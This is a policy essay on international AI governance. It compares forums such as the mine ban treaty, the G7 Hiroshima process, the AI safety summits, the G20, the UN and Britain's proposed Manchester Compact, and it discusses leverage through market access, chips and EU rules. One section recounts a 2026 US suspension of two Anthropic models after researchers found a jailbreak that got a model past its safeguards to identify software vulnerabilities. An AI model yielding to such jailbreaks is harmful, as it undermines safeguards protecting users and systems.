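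Austria supplied the draft of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Governments discussed its contents in Vienna in February 1997 and verification in Bonn in April. In Brussels in June, 97 of them signed a declaration promising to finish the text in Oslo and sign it that year. By the time formal negotiations opened in September, the participants had already committed to a ban, and the rules allowed them to settle disputes by a two-thirds vote.

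The United States joined the Oslo talks with conditions, among them an exception for mines in Korea and a delay of several years before parts of the treaty applied. The chair, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, gave the Americans an extra day to find support. They failed and withdrew their proposals, and the other governments adopted the treaty without the United States. A consensus rule would probably have forced those governments to accept the exceptions or give up the treaty. In December, 122 states signed it, and it came into force in March 1999.

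More than 160 states joined the mine ban treaty, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The legal trade in mines almost disappeared, and recorded casualties fell by more than half in the following 15 years, though money for clearance and the end of several wars also contributed. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. Russia has since laid mines across much of Ukraine, and five nearby states (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) have left the treaty in response. The ban did a great deal of good without the major powers, but it held least well among states that one of those powers threatened.

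A government could use the same method for AI, but it would achieve less. A country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers no matter who else signs, whereas an agreement to test frontier models before release would cover hardly any frontier laboratories if the United States and China stayed out. An agreement to share incident reports or test methods would suit a self-selected group better.

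### Japan's code for AI developers

Japan used a smaller forum in 2023, when it chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part. At their May summit in Hiroshima, the leaders started a process on generative AI, which produces text and images. By 30 October they had agreed 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced systems. They could finish in just over five months because the members were allies and only had to agree on what developers should do voluntarily.

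Japan also arranged for others to continue the work. In May 2024 it launched a "Friends Group" of about 50 countries that supported the process but had not negotiated the code. The OECD wrote a questionnaire on how companies follow the code, and about 20 organisations had answered it by the spring of 2025. Companies report on themselves and nobody checks their answers, so the process has improved disclosure more than safety. China also had no part in writing the code.

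The G7's leaders soon lost interest. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, noted that leaders at the June 2025 summit in Canada hardly discussed frontier safety, and that the summit's main statement on AI was about prosperity. The questionnaire continued because the OECD's staff did not need the G7 to raise the subject every year.

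### How the AI summits drifted from safety

Britain chose an even narrower topic for the Bletchley summit in November 2023, how to deal with the risks of frontier AI. It invited China despite protests from some of its own politicians. Officials had agreed the declaration before the ministers arrived, so Britain could publish it on the first day. South Korea and France had agreed to hold the next two summits, so at that point Britain seemed to have created a lasting series on AI safety.

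| Meeting | Who endorsed the main text | Who did not | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process, 2023 | G7 members; later about 50 supporting countries | China was not a party to the talks | Conduct of AI developers |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No major AI power present | Frontier risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China attended the ministers' session without signing | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
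| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India | The US and Britain | Investment, public benefit and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No major AI power present | Access, skills and growth |

In Seoul, ministers promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, with the Paris summit in mind. But France called its event the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and the public uses of AI. At the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement, as Stan recalled. Britain, which had founded the series at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, also refused, saying that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

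India's summit produced the declaration with the most signatures and the fewest demands. It covered seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and science. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reports that, on security, the declaration recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and proposed a voluntary library of tools and benchmarks. The summit also attracted more than $250 billion in investment commitments for AI infrastructure, which suggests that investment was part of what drew participants.

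Tallberg's point about rotation explains much of this drift. Each host could choose its own subject, and the series had no secretariat to insist on finishing the last one. Hosts with few frontier developers had good reason to care more about access to AI than about controlling it. The Trump administration also took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and governments had begun to see AI as a source of growth they might miss. A better handover at Bletchley might not have overcome those pressures, but a standing agenda item on thresholds would at least have required later hosts to explain why they had dropped it.

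### An American presidency against new rules

In 2026 the United States held the G20 presidency and used the same powers to discourage international regulation. The host draws up the guest list, and Washington left South Africa, the previous year's host, out of a finance meeting, according to iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg*. It also broke a long tradition by not inviting the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to the leaders' summit, according to The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20*. Citing unnamed sources, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had stripped the year's agenda of substance.

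AI stayed on the agenda, but as a question about growth. At a two-day ministers' meeting in North Carolina in September, the hosts presented the Carolina Principles for emerging technologies, and every member endorsed them, including China and Russia. Under the non-binding principles, governments should avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, work closely with companies when assessing new technologies, and consider what is lost by delaying a useful product, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told reporters that agreement had taken an enormous amount of work. He said that innovation as a driver of growth had brought the members together, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. If the hosts had asked how to restrain developers, the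 talks would probably have failed early.

The consensus is weaker evidence of American persuasion than it looks. Under it, governments should apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", in the wording MeriTalk quotes, and may still regulate what those rules cannot cover. So the EU can keep its AI Office, and a country with no plans for a regulator gave up nothing. Before the meeting, Canada had signalled that it wanted to balance innovation and public safety. During it, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen warned of new threats from AI and called for close international coordination, and two industry leaders, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, raised the need for international standards and oversight (InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026)).

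Even so, opponents of regulation will find the words useful. As Stan points out, the G20 cannot compel anyone, but governments cite its language when they act at home. If Britain proposes an international inspectorate, any member can now answer that Britain agreed in September to avoid new bodies.

The leaders' summit is due on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that belongs to the president's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The leaders will be asked to adopt the Carolina Principles formally. Britain has one useful opening, because the ministers' statement has a section on technical standards, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial* (2026) lists as "AI for standards and standards for AI". If the leaders' text keeps that section, Britain can present AISI's proposals as a way to carry out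 what the G20 has already agreed.

### China, the United Nations and Bridgetown

Other governments would prefer a different forum. China has favoured the United Nations since October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported a UN body and opposed exclusive groups. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which had more than 140 co-sponsors. It had adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in the same way four months earlier. The Assembly agrees easily on such resolutions because they are not binding.

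China has also tried to create its own forum. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. A host can influence an organisation's staff, timetable and first drafts, and China did not have that advantage at Bletchley or in the G7. China's proposals have focused on access to technology and equal rights for developing countries, and much less on how to test frontier models.

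Chinese officials and state media also suspect other countries' motives. Days before China endorsed the Carolina Principles, a social media account linked to its state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, Business Standard reported. A British standard that relied heavily on American developers' methods would face the same suspicion.

The UN's own forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Every member state can take part, and Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, which no government has to accept. It is therefore a good place to find out what most of the world wants from a standard, but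 not to settle a testing method.

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, tried to speed up progress with a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, explained why in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He said that AI models had broken into public websites and that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches that autumn, up from about 50 the year before. He also stressed that dangers arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards, not only in a few American and Chinese laboratories.

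The organisers had decided in advance not to negotiate rules. At the close, Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and to finish it within a year (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation (HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

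This list closely matches Britain's, but the participants in Bridgetown attached different conditions. They wanted regional pools of computing power and help with staff and equipment. According to figures Gill cited, rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Mottley wanted the power to switch off any AI system that her government buys. If a G20 text imposes reporting duties and offers nothing in return, these countries will see it as a rule meant to help them that they cannot afford to use.

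Barbados could bring the summit a perspective that no large AI power could, but it had little to bargain with. The final text was a political appeal by the hosts. Guterres had proposed a fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the text named no donors for it, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to decide whether the one-year deadline still matters.

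### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Burnham began his bid in September 2026, on the eve of the UN General Assembly, by telling reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its technical expertise and its relations with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The next day he promised the Assembly that Britain would work through the G20 towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). By 30 November the plan was called the Manchester Compact and had four safeguards, which the Prime Minister's Office published after he had appeared before MPs. The government has said little about how any of the safeguards would work.

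| Proposed safeguard | What negotiators would have to settle |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Which systems this covers, and how a developer proves that it can intervene |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, who hears of it and how soon |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Who appoints the experts, what they may see and who publishes their findings |
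| AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | Whether this creates any duty or only states an aim |

The second safeguard is the closest to ready for negotiation, because several governments already have reporting rules and the text could be short, containing a definition and a deadline. The fourth safeguard is so broad that every member could sign it without changing anything. It may still be useful diplomatically, because countries that care more about the benefits of AI than its dangers will want to see those benefits mentioned.

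The start and end of the timetable are clearer than the steps between them. AISI is supposed to publish proposed standards for discussion before the Miami summit, and Britain then takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. IBTimes UK reported that Burnham wants work to begin at once, with agreement at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. He has not announced when ministers will meet, which issues they will take first or when Britain will circulate a draft. Guterres's one-year deadline also falls in November 2027, and the UN Dialogue meets in May. Britain could use the May meeting to try out its draft on countries outside the G20, which would also reduce the risk of two rival texts in November.

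Partners are harder to find than meetings. The announcement named no government as a co-sponsor. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before his committee appearance and planned to speak to Altman, so he had by then done more visible work with companies than with states. In New York he had also announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The partnership gives him a way to approach Washington through cyber security, where both governments see a threat. It is not American support for the compact, and Trump has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX".

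Burnham takes his method from the 2008 financial crisis, when, as he told the Assembly, the G20 formed small working groups to agree principles that each country then put into practice. Banks were failing on both sides of the Atlantic, so most members badly wanted a deal. The precedent is encouraging, but it also led to the kind of new body that Washington now wants to avoid in AI. At the London summit in April 2009, which Britain chaired, the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board to monitor the financial system. Stan reports that in late summer 2026 the board's chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

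Other countries will judge whether Britain is an honest broker by how it handles the drafts. Britain has its own interests, since it would gain influence if AISI's methods became the common ones, and AISI needs American developers to give it access to their models. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder which country's private negotiating limits Britain would protect most carefully. Britain would do more to reassure others by publishing the drafts early and asking a country such as India or Brazil to run one of the working groups than by calling itself an honest broker.

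The hardest undecided question is what Britain will do if the United States refuses. South Africa faced this in 2025, when Trump boycotted its G20 summit. Envoys from the other members drafted a declaration without American input, and the leaders adopted it with language on climate change that Washington had opposed (Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*). In 2026 the United States got around the consensus rule another way, by issuing a presidency statement on trade imbalances that 19 countries supported and China did not, according to iDNES.cz. Either method would let Britain claim a result in Manchester, but would not commit the United States, which hosts most of the laboratories Burnham is worried about.

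Britain could follow Canada's example and prepare two texts. The G20 declaration would contain whatever all the members accept, probably shared test methods and a general promise to report incidents. A separate compact, open to any country and perhaps to firms, would contain the firmer duties, and governments could sign it in Manchester whether or not every G20 member did. If Britain announced this early, a reluctant government would know that it could stay out of the compact but could not weaken it. Washington might take offence and restrict AISI's access to American models, which may be why Burnham has not threatened to do this.

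The Manchester compact will also need follow-up at a later summit, or it could fade as the promises made at Bletchley did. South Korea is due to chair the G20 in 2028, and it has some stake in the subject because it hosted the Seoul summit. Britain could involve Korean officials in the drafting from the start and include in the text a requirement to report progress to the 2028 summit.

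## Using market access, technology and finance as leverage

A government that refuses to join the Manchester Compact will lose very little, because Britain has no large market or scarce technology to withhold. The United States and the EU have such assets. A structural leader can use them in four ways, which differ in what the leader gives up and when they fail.

### Four ways to use structural power

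Suppose that having no agreement on release thresholds is worth 5 to country C and belonging to one is worth 3, so C prefers to stay out. A stronger country could promise C a payment worth 3 for joining, perhaps to fund a testing institute, which would raise the value of joining to 6. It could threaten C with a tariff that costs it 3 if it stays out, which would lower the value of staying out to 2. It could also make access conditional, for example by selling advanced chips, worth 4 to C, only to countries that apply the thresholds, which would raise the value of joining to 7.

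Finally, the stronger country could take away the option of keeping things as they were. If it signs an agreement with other countries and investors move their money to the members, staying out might be worth only 2 to C, even though nobody has threatened C. C then joins, because membership is worth 3, but it is worse off than it was before the agreement.

In *Ruling the world* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber called this "go-it-alone power". His cases are European monetary union and NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The United States and Canada had already signed a trade agreement in 1988, which threatened to draw investment away from Mexico. Gruber argues that Mexico joined NAFTA because it could no longer have the situation it preferred, and that even members that join voluntarily may lose heavily compared with no cooperation at all. Richard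 Rosecrance, reviewing the book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, welcomed this explanation of why states join but disputed Gruber's reasons for the growing number of international institutions.

The leader has to pay what it promised if an offer works, and has to either carry out a threat or back down if the threat fails. Go-it-alone power avoids both problems, but only if the first members would gain from their agreement even if nobody else joined. Two countries could benefit from sharing a test method by themselves, but they would be bluffing if they announced a joint limit on the pace of AI development while a third country's laboratories were close behind.

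### How two countries brought about the Basel Accord

Banking regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs its first losses, so a bank with more capital is safer. But capital is more expensive than deposits. If shareholders expect a return of 15 per cent and depositors accept 5 per cent, a $100 loan costs the bank $5.80 a year to fund with $8 of capital and the rest in deposits, but $5.30 with $3 of capital. A country that requires its banks to hold more capital therefore gives their foreign competitors a cost advantage.

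In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its foreign debts, which put several large American banks in danger. The next year Congress told regulators to strengthen capital requirements and to encourage other countries to do the same. American banks complained that Japanese rivals with thinner capital were undercutting them. A committee of supervisors from 12 rich countries had been discussing capital requirements in Basel, Switzerland, but its members disagreed about what should count as capital.

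The United States and Britain then went ahead by themselves. On 8 January 1987, after three months of talks, they announced proposals for a common measure of capital. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) presented the proposals as a response to international banks' demands for convergence. The other supervisors had taken no part in the talks, and some European governments resented the announcement because they were working on common rules of their own.

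But New York and London were two of the world's main banking centres, and few large banks could operate without access to them. A foreign bank that wanted to expand there had to expect regulators to judge it by the new measure. Other governments could also see that they would lose influence over the text the longer they stayed out. Japan negotiated with the two countries during 1987, and that December the whole committee published a joint proposal. The final accord of July 1988 required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992.

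Scholars dispute whether the accord served everyone. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians wanted stricter rules without handicapping American banks, and that the accord achieved this by shifting much of the cost to foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. If they are right, the common benefit was incidental. In a study of how Japan carried out the accord, Quillin replies that Japanese officials significantly influenced the final draft and that investors saw it as a victory for Japanese banks. For example, Japan had won the right for its banks to count as capital 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on shares they owned. But investors may have been relieved that the terms were milder than they had feared, so their reaction does not show that Japan would have chosen an accord over none.

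The concession also turned out badly for Japan, because when share prices collapsed from 1990, the gains shrank and so did the banks' capital. The accord's wider benefits are easier to see. Researchers for the Basel Committee found that the average capital ratio of major banks in the leading economies rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996, though some of this would probably have happened anyway. Most countries with international banks eventually adopted the accord, including many that had no say in writing it.

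A pair of countries could try this with AI if between them they controlled something other countries could not avoid. Britain and the United States have the expertise to write a joint test method, but Britain no longer has a market comparable to London's in 1987. The United States and China together host nearly all the leading developers. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments would discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems (VOA, 2026). If they agreed on a method, other countries would find it hard to ignore, and might have as little say in it as the other supervisors had in January 1987.

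### Why companies follow European rules outside Europe

The EU can influence companies abroad without an agreement or threats to other governments. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how EU rules become entrenched in foreign markets because companies find it convenient to follow them there voluntarily. Bradford distinguishes this de facto effect from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

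Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions for the de facto effect:

- The market must be so large and wealthy that few global companies can afford to leave it.
- The government must have regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and powers to write rules and enforce them.
- It must be willing to make strict rules, since a company that already meets a stricter rule elsewhere has nothing to change.
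- The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go to another country.
- The company must find it impractical or unprofitable to follow different rules in different places. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

Non-divisibility can have several causes. Two companies can't merge in America and remain separate in Europe, so the strictest competition authority can stop a worldwide merger. A company may be technically unable to separate one region's data from another's. Separate production lines may cost too much, or customers elsewhere may object to getting less protection than Europeans do.

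Suppose a company earns a profit of 10 in the regulated market, before paying 3 to comply with the rule there. Applying the rule worldwide would cost another 2, while making a separate version for the regulated market would cost another 6. Complying everywhere would therefore cost 5, splitting the product would cost 9, and leaving the market would forfeit the profit of 10, so the company complies everywhere. Different costs for worldwide compliance or a separate version could change that decision.

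| Situation | Cost of complying everywhere | Cost of splitting the product | Cost of leaving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate version is expensive | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 10 | Comply everywhere |
| A separate version is cheap | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 10 | Split |
| Both ways of complying are expensive | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 10 | Leave |

The company might also stay in the market and ignore the rule if it expected weak enforcement, which is why Bradford includes regulatory capacity among her conditions.

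### Which AI duties spread beyond Europe

In August 2022, before the EU had finished its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) forecast in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* which parts of the Act would spread beyond the EU. They expected a de facto effect for some "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and systems for managing workers. They thought the duties on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cyber security were the most likely to spread, and bans the least likely. They also thought labels on AI-generated content were less likely to spread than those duties, because a company can easily add a label only for Europeans.

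They thought general-purpose models might be affected mainly because of what they called early forking. Some rules force a developer to change a product early in its development, after which it would have to maintain two versions. The draft law did not specifically cover general-purpose models, but the final Act does, and its duties for their developers took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later, and fines for these developers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

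A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it obeys the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. Chatham House, the British think-tank, notes that most major developers accept the code but considers it vulnerable to geopolitical pressure because it is not binding.

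Duties that apply during training resemble the first row of the table. A developer that had to protect its model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would gain nothing by leaving the same weights poorly protected on an American server. Training a second frontier model to ignore European copyright rules elsewhere would make little sense, because it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Tests for dangerous capabilities also belong in this group, at least when a company sells the same model everywhere. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training material, which people in any country can read.

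Reports to regulators are easier to limit to one jurisdiction. Under the code, a developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved, but it can do so without telling the Japanese or US governments. The work behind a safety report may therefore spread beyond the EU while the report itself goes only to the AI Office. This gives other governments a reason to want an agreement on sharing incident reports, even if the EU's rules are working well.

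Meta came close to the case in the third row in 2024, before the duties on general-purpose models began. It withheld from European users and developers new versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute with regulators was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training. Meta stayed in the European market, where it kept selling advertising and released other models.

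Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast therefore looks roughly right about how companies would respond, but it is hard to show that the EU caused their behaviour. Most leading developers had safety policies before August 2025, and several had promised in Seoul to write one. The EU has made some of what they were already doing a legal duty, which makes it harder for them to stop. This achieves less than changing their conduct would, but it is useful because companies can abandon voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

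The EU has had less success with other governments. According to Chatham House, many of the countries that might have copied its law have turned away from strict regulation and toward regional bodies or bilateral ties with the United States and China. This may slightly understate the EU's influence, because South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, shares some of the EU's risk-based approach, though it is far more lenient.

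Bradford expects companies that already follow EU rules to lobby for them elsewhere, as American exporters did with the bribery law. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU scheme, on environmental management, for which anyone had demonstrated such lobbying. A government that wants a multilateral agreement therefore can't rely on companies to produce one. Bradford also thinks the EU is most likely to seek a treaty where its market has too little influence. For AI, that probably includes laboratories' work on unreleased models.

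### Chips, supply chains and a missing condition

The United States has more control over AI than the EU does, because American companies design most of the advanced chips and host most of the leading models. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them, and it later persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of their own chipmaking machines. The stated aim was to limit China's military capabilities. The United States did not offer to relax the controls if Chinese developers tested their models or reported incidents, so the controls could slow those developers but gave them no reason to adopt a safety standard.

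The United States came closest to using chips to obtain a standard with a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule divided most of the world into groups and would have let companies in the middle group buy more chips if their data centres met American security requirements. It was meant to stop people from stealing models or diverting chips to China, so even this rule was about security more than testing. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In December it said it would let Nvidia, the leading chip designer, sell a more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Such a condition raises money and makes the controls harder to present as a safety measure.

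The American government has even threatened to use chips against regulation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he believed discriminated against American technology companies. A government considering whether to make access to its market depend on a safety standard has to allow for such threats. In the earlier example, a threatened loss greater than the benefit of the standard would be enough to stop it.

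Members of Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States launched in December 2025, promise to secure the minerals, chips, energy and transport on which AI depends, and can expect investment and closer trade in return. The founding declaration calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity but sets no threshold or test for them (Sengupta, *'Historic milestone': India-US sign declaration on key AI initiative 'Pax Silica'*, 2026). In June 2026, 35 countries signed a related declaration on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the coalition, said then that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

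On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Its text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and proposes five working groups. One would work on the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the American government's preferred term for AI, and another on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*.

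Pax Silica's members include many of the countries that make AI chips and the machinery used to produce them, though the coalition was not an attempt to obtain a safety standard. Members could agree to supply only data centres that met a shared security rule, and Britain could suggest this in the group on security and resilience. Britain would probably have to present the rule as protection against theft. Chatham House describes the coalition as based on exchanging economic benefits rather than on common values, which suggests that members will ask what they gain from any new condition. The American government is discussing safety with China separately, so it is not yet using Pax Silica as leverage in those talks.

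### Eighteen days without two models

In June 2026 the American government used its power over a single company, Anthropic. On 9 June Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later the government banned all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

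The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models could find them too. It had an interest in saying so, but the terms that ended the dispute suggest that the original problem was fairly narrow.

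The government lifted the ban on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and users regained access the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised American agencies more access to advanced models before release, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government tests. Some of these commitments extended an arrangement nearly two years old.

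The most useful result for other countries may be a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. There was no agreed scale before, and this one could help define what counts as an incident in Britain's proposed reporting rules.

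But the government probably did not set out to obtain a standard. Its relations with Anthropic were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the ban ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A federal judge had called an earlier government ban on Anthropic's products retaliation, though an appeals court sided with the military (eWeek, 2026, *Anthropic vs Washington*).

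The dispute with the Pentagon can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also had to wait for the government's approval before offering a limited preview of GPT-5.6 that month. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both companies objected to case-by-case decisions, and Anthropic called for a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Their objection is valid for leverage in general, because a company can meet a condition only if it knows what the condition is, and competitors can learn from the case only if the government explains its decision. The order produced concessions in less than three weeks, far faster than any summit, but other developers still didn't know how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act.

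### Making market access depend on safety

Macron has proposed tying market access to safety principles, which would set an explicit condition for every developer. The Paris call he launched in November is voluntary, and the French presidency's communiqué specified no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A company that breaks its promises under the call can therefore keep selling its models.

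The EU already has much of the necessary law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Macron's idea would add to this if countries outside the EU set the same condition. In the last row of the table, the company left a market worth 10 because complying would have cost 11. If several countries with a combined market worth 25 adopted the same rule, the company would comply. This works only if the rules are the same, since a company that must meet five different tests pays for five sets of changes and may leave the smaller markets one by one.

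Combining markets in this way would also give Britain some influence over American developers. The Montreal Protocol went further and restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. With AI, it would be more natural to set conditions for developers than for countries, because a company can comply even if its government refuses to sign. American companies could then join without waiting for the US government, though it would probably object.

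The participating governments would also have to be willing to go without a model that failed. If a new model were much better than the alternatives, hospitals and banks would complain within days, and a government that gave in once would find it hard to make the threat again. The condition would be most credible for a model's first release, before customers depended on it.

### What leverage costs

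Governments tend to resent another country's leverage over them even when they share its aims. At the G7 summit in June 2026, days after the order against Anthropic, Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme under which approved countries or companies could keep using advanced American models. The scheme would make access conditional, but its purpose was to help partners defend against cyberattacks, and nobody announced a safety standard they would have to meet.

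Customers can resent leverage too. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* points out that companies pass the costs of strict European standards on to consumers around the world. Those consumers cannot vote for the European Parliament, and their governments may be reluctant to sign an agreement that seems to confirm rules they did not help make.

Buyers who fear losing access look for substitutes. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*), and France promised more money for its own AI industry. The European Commission has planned large computing centres and laws to reduce reliance on American companies, although critics think Europe is years behind. If an American model is worth 10 to a European buyer and the best alternative is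 worth 6, the buyer would lose 4 if the model were withdrawn, but only 2 once the alternative improves to 8.

China has gone further, supporting domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and, in December 2024, banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in retaliation for the chip controls (Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*). It also dominates rare earth processing, which gives it leverage of its own. Each time a leader uses a technological advantage, it encourages others to do without the technology, so it should use the advantage early and for something it wants badly.

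Trade law restricts conditions on market access less than governments sometimes claim, but it affects how governments should write them. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles. They accepted the aim but objected that the United States had negotiated seriously with only some countries and had insisted on essentially its own programme. The United States then offered talks to the countries that had complained and accepted equally effective ways of protecting turtles, and in 2001 the judges upheld the revised measure. A government that wants to exclude unsafe AI models would have a stronger legal case if it first tried to negotiate a common standard, applied it equally to domestic developers and accepted equivalent tests from abroad.

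It is not fully clear which trade rules apply to AI. The WTO's agreement on technical regulations covers goods, but a model that people use over the internet is probably a service. Governments can also defend trade restrictions on national security grounds, as the United States did when China challenged its chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. The WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. Governments are therefore likely to worry more about retaliation than about a legal defeat.

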